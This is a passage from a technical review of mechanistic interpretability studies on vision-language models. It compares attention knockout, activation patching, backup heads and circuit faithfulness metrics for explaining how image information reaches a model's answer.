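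Regression on random combinations of heads can detect heads that ablating one at a time misses. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the model to name the suitcase, so ablating just one has no effect. If each combination instead leaves each head on with probability one half, the answer is always right when the first head is on and right half the time when it is off. Its coefficient is therefore 0.5, as is the other head's. Two heads that are both necessary would also have coefficients of 0.5, so these coefficients don't show whether the heads are substitutes.

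Kim and colleagues tested whether heads can substitute for one another. They cut off all heads, then reconnected the most important ones until the answer's score reached 80% of its normal value. They also started with the intact model and cut off the most important heads until the score fell below 20%. The second procedure required considerably more heads, and the difference grew with model size. A relatively small set of heads can therefore carry enough information to name the object, but many others can carry it when that set is missing.

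A head's importance did not correlate with how strongly it attended to the image. Early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to the image but contributed little, while the important heads were mostly in the middle to late layers. Rewording the question barely changed the heads' coefficients in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where their average cosine similarity across prompts was at least 0.91. The important heads also tended to be similar across photos of the same kind of object, regardless of the object's size and position.

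### Which text tokens the heads write to

Kim and colleagues then kept only the heads needed to reach 80% of the normal score and blocked one text token at a time from attending to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking had much effect only for the word "Assistant" at the start of the reply and the colon after it. When just three tokens from this text could attend to the image, the model kept 97.7% of the remaining score. The question seemed to receive almost no useful visual information.

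This fits Golovanevsky and colleagues' finding that patching "Assistant" had the largest effect in LLaVA. It could also explain why the model in Neo and colleagues' study often named an object that its last token could not attend to. But Kim and colleagues removed the less important heads before this test, so they identified a sufficient route, and the intact model could also be sending visual information through the question.

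Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, reached nearly the opposite result with Qwen3-VL-8B. They selected 100 heads by how strongly the words of a question attend to the relevant part of an image. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about photos and blocked these heads from attending to the image. Blocking them only at the question and its answer options lowered the probability of the right answer by about 14 percentage points, while blocking them only at the last token had no effect.

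The questions may account for much of this difference. "What is the main object in the image?" gives the model nothing specific to match against the image until it has processed the whole question. When the question lists possible answers, the model can compare each one with the image as it processes the text. Kadir and Sonntag also selected heads that are active at the question's words, so their test was more likely to find an effect there. Running both types of question on both models would show whether the difference comes from the task or the model.

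### Heads that choose between the image and prior knowledge

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the recolored photos to study how a model chooses between two answers. They showed it a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?". They tested five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families and kept only photos for which the model answered both questions correctly.

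They copied the last token's state between the runs on the two questions. When they patched whole layers, most of the effect arose in windows of 7 to 16 layers that began 52–76% of the way through the model. They then patched single heads in both directions and combined the effects into one score. Heads that scored more than two standard deviations from the average counted as "promoting" if they moved the answer toward the other run's answer, and as "suppressing" if they moved it away. Together, the two groups make up 2.5–4.8% of all heads.

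Setting the outputs of the promoting heads to zero at the last token changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual color, but only 0.8–7.5% of those about the visible color. Without these heads, the models mostly reported the color in the photo, whichever color the question asked about. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge.

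The heads do seem necessary for answers from prior knowledge. Removing the suppressing heads changed only 0.5–19.2% of those answers, so removing heads does not generally have this effect. Lietzow and colleagues also say that patching single heads is sufficient to restore answers from prior knowledge, but their figures do not support this. Copying a head's state from the run on the visible color into the run on the usual color flipped 26.9–74.0% of answers, which shows that the prior-knowledge answer is easy to disrupt. Copying in the other direction, which would test whether a head can produce that answer, flipped at most 2.6%.

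The contrast between "default" and "override" may also partly reflect how confident the models were. With recolored photos, they correctly named the usual color in only 17.7–55.7% of cases. They may have preferred even those correct answers by only a small margin, so that a modest disturbance was enough to flip them. Lietzow and colleagues describe the promoting heads as moving the logit difference in both directions, which fits this explanation. Comparing answers with equal margins would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

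The results also depend on the choice of prompts. When Lietzow and colleagues instead kept the question the same and changed the photo, removing the promoting heads flipped 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the visible color. Some models therefore also depend on particular heads to report the visible color.

Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads into "writing" and "routing" heads. Writing heads are in late layers, and decoding the change in their output puts the visible color among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most other classified heads almost never do this, so the researchers infer that these heads direct the flow of information. Attention patterns support this in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, where these heads give the image about 19–24 percentage points more of their attention when the question is about the visible color. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changes, so the evidence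 that they route information is mostly that they do not write the answer directly.

### A few strong heads and a narrow pathway

Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer from their mediation fractions that a handful of heads carry nearly the entire effect, with little redundancy. Scores for single heads cannot establish this, because they need not add up to the total effect, and many weak heads may together contribute as much as the strongest ones. A better test would restore the top heads together, then restore all the other heads without them. If only a few heads carry the effect, the first restoration should produce a large effect and the second almost none.

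In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so finding 2.5–4.8% of heads beyond that cutoff is not evidence of a narrow pathway. That share also includes suppressing heads. Each model has between 8 and 24 promoting heads, or about 1.6–3.8% of all heads. Removing the promoting heads has a large effect, which is much better evidence that they matter than their number is.

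Small samples mainly affect the exact order of the heads. If none of LLaVA's 1,024 heads had an effect, the highest average would still be a little over three standard errors above zero by chance. Chance would not make the strongest heads cluster in a few neighboring layers, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues' layer ranges are more credible than their top-ten lists. They report no test of how much those lists change with different photos. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their selection on four fifths of their examples and found exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 repetitions.

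A stable list can still depend heavily on how researchers measure importance. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by attention to a target region and compared the top 100 under different conditions:

| Change in the method | Heads that stayed in the top 100 (median) |
|---|---|
| Different half of the same data | 96–99 (range) |
| Comic strips or photos | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Tokens whose attention they measured | 49 |

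They also found that stopping the 100 heads that attend most to the image from attending to it had no measurable effect on the answers. Blocking the most effective set they found lowered the probability of the right answer by about 13 percentage points, far more than blocking any of 250 random sets from the same layers. The model could still answer many questions with that set blocked, so visual information on this task seems to have more routes than a set of 100 heads can capture.

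### What recurs across models

The layer ranges differ partly because the studies measured different steps:

| Study | Model | Change between runs | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA, 7B | Words that refer to the image | Feed-forward layers 1–4 |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Photo, patched at "Assistant" | Photo heads in layers 14–20 |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Object removed | Heads in layers 11–16 |
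| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B | Object removed | Heads in layers 16–22 |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Five models | Wording of the question, patched at the last token | Windows starting at 52–76% of depth |

Studies most consistently find that the heads that affect the answer are mostly in the middle and later layers. Kim and colleagues found this in models from four families, although the exact layers varied. Basu and colleagues found an effect in early layers, but their result is compatible with this pattern because they changed the wording of the question and patched the words that refer to the image, not the last token.

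LLaVA models often settle on an answer earlier than Qwen models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found average crossovers at 42% of depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 71% in Qwen2-VL-7B. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports a similar contrast when an image contradicts a written statement, with LLaVA-v1.6 committing in its middle layers and Qwen2.5-VL changing sharply in its late layers. But LLaVA-OneVision, which uses a Qwen2 language model, has its crossover at 60%, so the difference may come more from the language model than from how LLaVA processes images. The depth also depends on the question. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about size instead of color, the crossover moved from 66% to 55% in InternVL2-8B and from 37% to 54% in InternVL2-26B.

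The same heads in a model can matter for quite different questions. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their search on unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and again found most of the promoting heads they had found with colors, including all 12 in the larger PaliGemma. Removing the promoting heads found on these scenes changed 38–59% of answers from prior knowledge, though they had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

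Many of these head studies rely on images that contradict the model's prior knowledge, which could activate heads that ordinary images do not. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) compares eleven models from eight architectures and finds that, in most of them, image evidence reaches the answer by the same pathway whether the image contradicts that knowledge or agrees with it.

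## When knockout and patching disagree about the same task

Attention knockout and activation patching can indicate different routes for the same task in the same model. Salazar and colleagues applied both to the same questions, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, and repeated the core experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Patching indicated that Qwen names objects by the direct pathway, but the model named them just as well when knockout stopped its last token from attending to the image.

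The questions cover recognition ("What is the person holding?"), spatial relations ("Where is the cup in relation to the plate?") and localization ("Where is the dog in the image?"). The synthetic version of each task has 400 images of colored shapes on a white three-by-three grid. The natural version uses photos from COCO, Visual Genome and similar collections, with 146 questions for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization. Unless stated otherwise, the prompt asks for a one-word answer without listing options.

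### Three interventions on the same questions

For paired patching, Salazar and colleagues ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers. They copied the query tokens' hidden states from one run into the other, in every layer, and left the image tokens alone. They could then tell from the answer whether the copied query states or the image tokens had more influence. The second image was a mirror image of the first for natural relations and localization, and a photo of a different object for recognition.

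The knockouts blocked one connection at a time, again in every layer. The knockout columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last experiment replaced the image with random noise and copied in the query tokens' states from the run on the real image.

| Images | Task | Answers that follow the copied query states | Image → last token blocked | Image → query tokens blocked | Query tokens → last token blocked | Correct with a noise image |
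|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Recognition | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 82% |
| Natural | Relations | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 95% |
| Natural | Localization | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 96% |
| Synthetic | Recognition | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Synthetic | Relations | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Synthetic | Localization | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

In natural recognition, the answer followed the query tokens in only 2 of 61 pairs. Patching one layer at a time was consistent with this, since the image tokens kept a strong effect until late in the model and the query tokens had no effect in any layer. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the query tokens in the middle layers and then to the last token.

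Knocking out the direct pathway, by contrast, left recognition intact, and the gain of 1.4 points is two questions out of 146. The noise experiment suggests that recognition survived because the query tokens' states from an ordinary run contain enough information to name the object in 82% of cases. The figure rises to 92% with a black or white image instead of noise, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the noise.

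Salazar and colleagues conclude that Qwen normally recognizes objects through the direct pathway and can fall back on the text-mediated one. In the patching experiments, the preferred pathway stayed the same when they reworded the questions, patched three neighboring layers at once, supplied the start of the model's reply, or used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

The model also seems to have a fallback for relations, which the paper emphasizes less. When the query tokens could not attend to the image, accuracy on natural relations fell from 85% to 50%, which is still above the 26% reached without any image. On synthetic relations, the model still answered 89.5% correctly. Visual information must therefore have reached the last token by a route other than the one patching identified.

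LLaVA-1.5 shows the reverse disagreement. Patching its query tokens had no effect on shape recognition, but blocking those tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its accuracy without an image. Salazar and colleagues describe such losses as typical of tasks that rely on the text-mediated pathway, which doesn't fit the patching result. The knockout may simply have damaged the model, since a model that always names the same shape would score about 25%. Or the query tokens may need to take up general information about the image before the last token can extract the shape. Patching wouldn't detect this, because the two images in a pair differ only in the shape.

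### Perfect accuracy with a restoration score of 0.08

In synthetic localization, inserting the query states into the run on noise gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score of only 0.08. The restoration score uses the probability of the correct answer among all words in the vocabulary, whereas accuracy here compares only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right".

The patched model ranked "center" first in 399 of 400 cases. The correct direction therefore received little probability, but it always ranked above the other three directions. When the prompt listed the options, the restoration score rose to 0.80.

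The query states clearly contain the shape's position, but they do not reproduce the model's normal behavior. On the intact images, the model's first choice was "left" or "right" in 216 cases and "center" in the other 184, which are presumably the images with the shape at the top or bottom. After patching, almost all of the "left" and "right" answers became "center". The 100% accuracy means that the information is available for choosing among four words, not that the text-mediated pathway alone would let the model answer correctly.

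### Special tokens left open

Neither the patches nor the knockouts covered the special tokens, which include template tokens between the question and the model's reply. These template tokens can attend to both the question and the image, and the last token can attend to them.

The knockouts show that the template tokens after the question carry information about which two objects the question is about. When the last token could not attend to any query token, accuracy on natural relations fell by only 1.5 points. The last token still needs this information, and the image tokens cannot supply it because they come before the question. Apart from the query tokens, only the template tokens could have supplied it.

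If the template tokens can relay the question, they can probably relay visual information too. This weakens the conclusion that the model reroutes through the text when the direct pathway is blocked, because the image could still reach the last token through either the query tokens or the template tokens. The noise experiment shows that the query tokens could supply the answer, but not that they did so during the knockout. Blocking both the query tokens and the last token from the image would help distinguish the two routes. If the model still named the objects, the visual information would have to pass through the template tokens.

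The special tokens also affect how to read the paired patches, because they keep their states from the original image and anything they pass on counts toward the image's side. An apparently direct pathway may therefore run partly through a template token. Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5, the tokens for "Assistant" and the colon after it could supply nearly all the visual information needed to name an object.

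### How task, images and prompt reconcile the earlier accounts

Neo and colleagues studied questions that ask for an object's name and inferred a direct pathway, while Zhang and colleagues studied six other types of questions and inferred a text-mediated one. The patching results suggest that both could be right about the questions they studied.

Prompt wording affects patching results for recognition. When Salazar and colleagues added "Answer only with" and a list of shapes, patching the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer to the other image's shape. The same happened with natural photos. Accuracy was about the same with and without the list, so difficulty does not explain the change. A likely reason is that the list, unlike an open question, contains words such as "star" that can attend to the image and register a match, so the last token only has to retrieve it.

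Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types include the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?". Two others require comparing objects or combining facts about them, which resembles the relations task more than recognition. The last concerns an object's position in a natural photo, and for such questions patching also favors the text-mediated pathway. Based on Salazar and colleagues' results, we would therefore expect the query tokens to be important for all six types.

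The effect of the images is less clear. Qwen and InternVL use the direct pathway to localize a lone shape and the text-mediated pathway to localize an object in a photo. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photo contains distractors, so the model first has to find the object the question names. But LLaVA-1.5 used the query tokens for localization even with a single shape on a white background.

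This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Salazar and colleagues did not patch Zhang and colleagues' questions. A closer test would remove the options from the two-option questions and check whether the effect moves back to the image tokens. It would also have to use LLaVA-1.5, the model behind both earlier accounts. Salazar and colleagues have less evidence on that model, which answered only 28.5% of the synthetic relations questions correctly, close to chance, and their knockouts of it do not include natural recognition. The fallback may be weaker in LLaVA, which Neo and colleagues found lost about a third of its answers when the last token could not attend to the object and its surroundings, whereas Qwen lost none when the whole image was blocked.

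The three tasks do not include image description, for which Kaduri and colleagues found a mixture of both pathways. Each word in a description could draw on a different source.

### Two accounts of spatial reasoning

The same kind of conflict arose in research on spatial reasoning. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about natural photos. They swapped hidden states between runs on a photo and its mirror image, one layer at a time. Image tokens affected the answer in early layers, and text tokens affected it from the middle layers on. Swapping only the hidden states at the object words, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. They infer that the model attaches an object's location to its name and then reasons within the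 text.

As a control, Kang and colleagues swapped states between a photo and a recolored version. The measured effects ranged from about −20 to 20 times the original difference. Recoloring a photo hardly changes the probability of "left", so their score divides by a number close to zero, which can produce this much noise. They instead take the noise as a sign that the mirror swap isolates spatial information.

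Cui and colleagues instead used rows of three objects and asked for a property of one of them, as in "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". In Qwen2-VL-7B, they copied the last token's state from a run with different colors and a different direction in the question. The result depended on the layer (counting from 0):

| Layers patched | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| 0–19 | The original answer |
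| 20–22 | The color, in the original image, of the square at the position that was correct in the other run |
| 23–27 | The correct color from the other run |

The last token therefore holds the position of the relevant square first and its color only later. Cui and colleagues also swapped the left and right strips of image tokens, keeping the colors but reversing the positions. Making this swap at any layer up to about 24 switched the answer to the square on the other side, so the model was still using the image tokens at that depth.

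Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task and the images. Kang and colleagues ask for a relation in natural photos, while Cui and colleagues ask for an attribute in simple drawings. The images are probably not the main reason, because the model relied on the query tokens when Salazar and colleagues tested relations in synthetic images. But the attribute task also requires a relation, since the model has to find the square to the left of the green one. The disagreement may instead come from the kind of word the model has to produce. The query tokens could determine which position to look at, and the last token could then get the color from the image. Cui and colleagues' patches of the image tokens and the last token are consistent with this, but they don't show what the query tokens contribute.

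### Patches that activate dormant pathways

Kang and colleagues went on to isolate the location signal in the object words. They placed each of $N$ objects in every cell of a four-by-four grid and computed

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi(o_n, i, j) - \bar{\phi}(o_n)\right]$$

where $\phi(o_n, i, j)$ is the hidden state of the word for object $o_n$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and $\bar{\phi}(o_n)$ is its average over all cells. Adding the signal for the opposite side to an object's word reversed the model's preference between two answers in a median of about 64% of cases across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

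The signal can change answers, but the random vectors did so quite often too. Kang and colleagues report scaling the added vector to five times the length of the hidden state, but also write that this roughly preserves the state's length. If the factor of five is right, the altered states lie far outside the normal range, and the vector could work through a part of the model that ordinary photos do not activate.

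Researchers have debated this possibility for text-only models. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher copies from a run with input 5. Copying $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying only the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ turns the hidden state into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. This second patch creates a route that the network does not otherwise use, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is zero in every ordinary run.

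They report a similar case in GPT-2-small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Copying one learned direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They conclude that the direction worked mostly by activating a dormant pathway.

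Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can fail this test too. In the small network, they apply the test to $h_3$, the direction everyone accepts. After they remove the ignored part, the patch changes the output to 1.8 instead of 5.

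That number depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than the original and which Wu and colleagues don't rescale. Rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, removes the loss and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss even larger. But the diagonal direction then passes the test as well. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, so the example gives little support to either side.

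Wu and colleagues also object that in GPT-2 the learned direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider accuracy too strict a measure for a single layer, because several components usually contribute to an answer, and one that supplies half of the preference is important even if it cannot reverse the answer alone. Their argument seems reasonable, but it does not show that the network uses the direction.

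More recently, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained how copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two states, $w$ the gradient of the answer's score, and $d$ a direction of unit length. For small changes,

$$w^\top\delta = w^\top d d^\top\delta + w^\top(I - dd^\top)\delta$$

The left side is the effect of copying the whole state, and the right side is the sum of the effects of copying the direction and everything else. The direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has an opposing effect. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, that opposing effect would have to be about 55 percentage points. Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that training a direction to maximize its effect favors directions with larger effects than the whole state. They propose the whole state's effect as the standard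 of comparison, but consider it a matter of interpretation whether a larger effect is an illusion.

Salazar and colleagues copied whole states and trained nothing, so this kind of selection cannot explain their results. Their fallback also differs from the dormant unit $h_2$, because the query tokens contain real information about the photo in ordinary runs. However, the image tokens never represent a suitcase while the query tokens represent a dog in those runs. Grant and colleagues acknowledge having no general method for telling when such a departure from normal states is harmful.

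### Backup heads and self-repair

Text-only models can also keep working after a researcher removes a part they normally use. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified three heads in GPT-2-small that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this work had taken over. They suspected that the model had learned this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

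In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the later layers changed. A later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

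Cui and colleagues describe a backup that replaces missing information rather than a blocked route. They replaced each square's image tokens with those of a square of the same color shown alone in the center of an image, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty image. This removed the information about the squares' order that the image encoder had supplied. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected by chance. On the questions it still answered correctly, patching the squares' tokens in layers 11–20 switched the answer, so the language model had apparently worked out the order itself. Pixtral-12B seems to work out the order this way even with intact images, so a backup in one model can be the usual mechanism in another.

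Salazar and colleagues rely on a shaky comparison when they see their result as a stronger form of self-repair. They contrast Qwen's almost complete recovery with the partial recovery of text-only models, but they measured accuracy, whereas McGrath and colleagues measured the score of a word. A model that loses 30% of that score may still give the right answer every time. Wang and colleagues' text-only model also came close to complete recovery, with a loss of 5%.

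In Chinchilla, later layers changed their output after the intervention, but in Salazar and colleagues' knockout, the query tokens cannot change because they come before the last token. The knockout may cause the last token to start using the query tokens' visual information, or the last token may have been using it all along.

### Whether a conflict reveals ordinary use

Paired patching measures which of two sources prevails when they disagree. In an ordinary run the sources agree, and both could contribute, so paired patching may not show which pathway a model uses in its standard computation, although Salazar and colleagues argue that it does.

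Suppose the last token adds up evidence for "suitcase" over "dog". The image tokens contribute 10 points toward the object they represent, and the query tokens contribute 5. Neither contribution changes when the other is missing.

| Experiment on the suitcase photo | Score of "suitcase" minus "dog" | Probability of "suitcase" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 10 + 5 = 15 | Over 0.999 |
| Query states copied from the dog photo | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.993 |
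| Last token blocked from the image | 5 | 0.993 |
| Last token blocked from the query tokens | 10 | Over 0.999 |
| Noise image, query states from the suitcase photo | 5 | 0.993 |

This model would produce the same pattern as Qwen on recognition. In a conflict the answer always follows the image, no knockout changes the answer, and the query tokens are sufficient by themselves. Yet the model has no default or backup pathway, and a third of the evidence comes from the query tokens in every ordinary run.

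The restoration score would not reveal this, because copying the dog's query states raises the probability of "dog" only to 0.007. The logit difference would reveal it, because it falls from 15 to 5, a third of the way to −15. Salazar and colleagues report probabilities and the model's top answers, so their results cannot rule out a substantial contribution from the losing source. The results do show that the image tokens dominate in recognition and the query tokens in relations.

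One of Salazar and colleagues' knockouts suggests that a losing source does affect ordinary answers. Patching indicates that InternVL localizes objects in photos mainly through the query tokens, but blocking its last token from attending to the image raised accuracy on the Visual Genome localization questions from 27.6% to 41.2%. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct pathway from the image to the last token can act as a noisy competing signal. If so, information from the image tokens was reaching the last token before the knockout, although some of the gain could come from the knockout increasing the remaining attention weights.

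A more informative test would remove the visual information from the query tokens without contradicting the image. A researcher could replace the query tokens' states with an average over many photos paired with the same question, then measure the change in the logit difference. A change would suggest that the query tokens contribute when both sources agree, if the averaged states do not disturb the model in other ways. If nothing changed, the last token might still be compensating, as the later layers did in Chinchilla.

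McGrath and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring a layer's direct contribution without an intervention. They multiply the layer's output in an intact run by the matrix that converts hidden states into word scores. In a vision-language model, the same calculation could split the last token's attention output into the part from the image tokens and the part from the query tokens, and show how much each contributes to the score for "suitcase". It would miss contributions that depend on further processing by later layers, so it works best alongside patching.

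## Testing a located pathway by removing, isolating or editing it

A high mediation fraction shows that a head's output can change the answer when copied into another run, but not that the top-ranked heads together produce the answer in an ordinary run. To test this, researchers switch off the located heads, or switch off everything else and check whether the model still answers. They also edit the located parts, reasoning that a correct account of a mechanism should show how to improve it.

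### Removing heads in order of importance

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked the heads by their average mediation fraction, once for localization and once for classification, and removed progressively more heads from the top of each ranking. As a control, they removed heads with mediation fractions close to zero. They removed each head by setting its output to zero, and measured only localization accuracy.

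Removing the localization heads lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of control heads. Removing even a large share of the control heads lowered accuracy only slightly. The patching experiments changed one head at a time, in a run on a photo without the object. This experiment removed many heads together while the model processed the intact photo, so its results suggest that the top-ranked heads are necessary for normal localization, at least as a group.

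The control could be stricter. Nearly all heads outside layers 11–16 of LLaVA have mediation fractions close to zero, so the control heads probably come mostly from other layers. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the layers rather than the particular heads. Removing random heads from the same layers would separate the two effects.

Setting the heads' outputs to zero also deletes any part that is the same for every photo, such as a part that makes the model write coordinates instead of words. The removal test can therefore detect contributions that patching misses, but a drop in accuracy does not measure only the loss of visual information. Zeros can also distort what later layers compute, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2-small. A more specific test would replace each head's output with its output for the photo without the object.

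Removing the classification heads also lowered localization accuracy sharply. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. But the two tasks share 15 to 20 of their top 50 heads, so removing the classification heads also removes many localization heads. The classification heads that aren't shared might also do something both tasks need, such as matching the word "suitcase" to the right image tokens, in which case neither task would have to come first.

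One could remove only the classification heads that are not on the localization list, and also check whether classification still works without the localization heads. Even a clear asymmetry would be hard to interpret, because localization is more fragile overall. Replacing a random 48% of InternVL's image tokens lowered localization by 13.6 points and classification by only 1.6. A more direct test would use a photo of a dog and a cat. The classification heads' outputs would be copied from a run in which the model is asked for the dog's box into a run in which it is asked for the cat's. If the model then drew the box around the dog, localization would evidently be using the object identity that these heads carry.

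### Keeping only the claimed pathway

In an isolation test, the researcher lets the chosen components work normally and replaces the outputs of all the others. The chosen part of the network is called a circuit. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which applies this test to vision-language models, takes the replacement outputs from a prompt with a different answer. It measures a circuit's faithfulness, the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces:

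$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{LD_n^{\text{circuit}} - LD_n^{\text{none}}}{LD_n^{\text{full}} - LD_n^{\text{none}}}$$

$LD$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the other prompt's answer. The three values come from the run with only the circuit intact, the run with every component replaced, and the ordinary run. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the full model.

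Faithfulness scores can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small text-only model. Such a circuit probably leaves out components that normally suppress the answer. When the researchers added more components, the score slowly approached 1.

A faithful circuit need not be complete. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups and components that work against the answer. To test this, researchers remove the same subset $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$. With $P$ as the performance that remains, the difference should be small for every subset:

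$$\left|P(C \setminus K) - P(M \setminus K)\right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a circuit contains the main heads for naming the suitcase but not the backup heads. It names the suitcase by itself, so it is faithful. If the researcher removes the main heads from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the full model still answers, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. A circuit of 50 heads has about $10^{15}$ subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

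Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the GPT-2-small circuit for naming the person who receives something, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had described. The circuit's original score was 87%, but some equally reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

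| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Insert values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions belong to the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

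The last row follows from arithmetic. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the circuit recovers 4 out of a total of 4.5, or 89%. Averaging the separate percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138% instead. The formula in *Same Task, Different Circuits* also averages separate ratios, so it can be distorted in the same way.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

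They also studied tiny networks that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit was known. One network calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether the researcher counts working out positions as part of the task. The same choice arises in the suitcase example, where the circuit has to include whatever makes the model answer with a noun if the other components are replaced with zeros, but not if the replacement values come from a run on another photo with the same question.

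The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), makes scores easier to compare by fixing the models, the inputs and the replacement values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it. The organizers score a method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so a method cannot win just because one circuit size happens to suit it. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Such filtering might also help with the rankings of heads in vision-language models, for which Schaumlöffel and colleagues used only 50 pairs of photos.

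A circuit may also fail on slightly different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested small GPT-2 circuits on variants of the name task. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, was hardly faithful even on such sentences (0.07), and its faithfulness fell to −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Most of this evidence comes from text-only models or toy networks. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that methods for tracing connections between components had been developed and tested only on language models, and extends them to image-only models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits from Gemma3-4B and calls them genuine causal mechanisms, citing experiments in which changing a circuit changed the model's behavior. Such experiments show that the circuit influences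 the answer, which is a weaker claim than saying it is faithful or complete.

### Answering from a compressed context

Kaduri and colleagues ran an experiment with InternVL2-76B that amounts to an isolation test. The model answered yes/no questions using only the stored states of an earlier request to describe the photo and, in each layer, the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention. With this "compressed context", as they call it, the model kept 96% of the accuracy it reached with the whole image.

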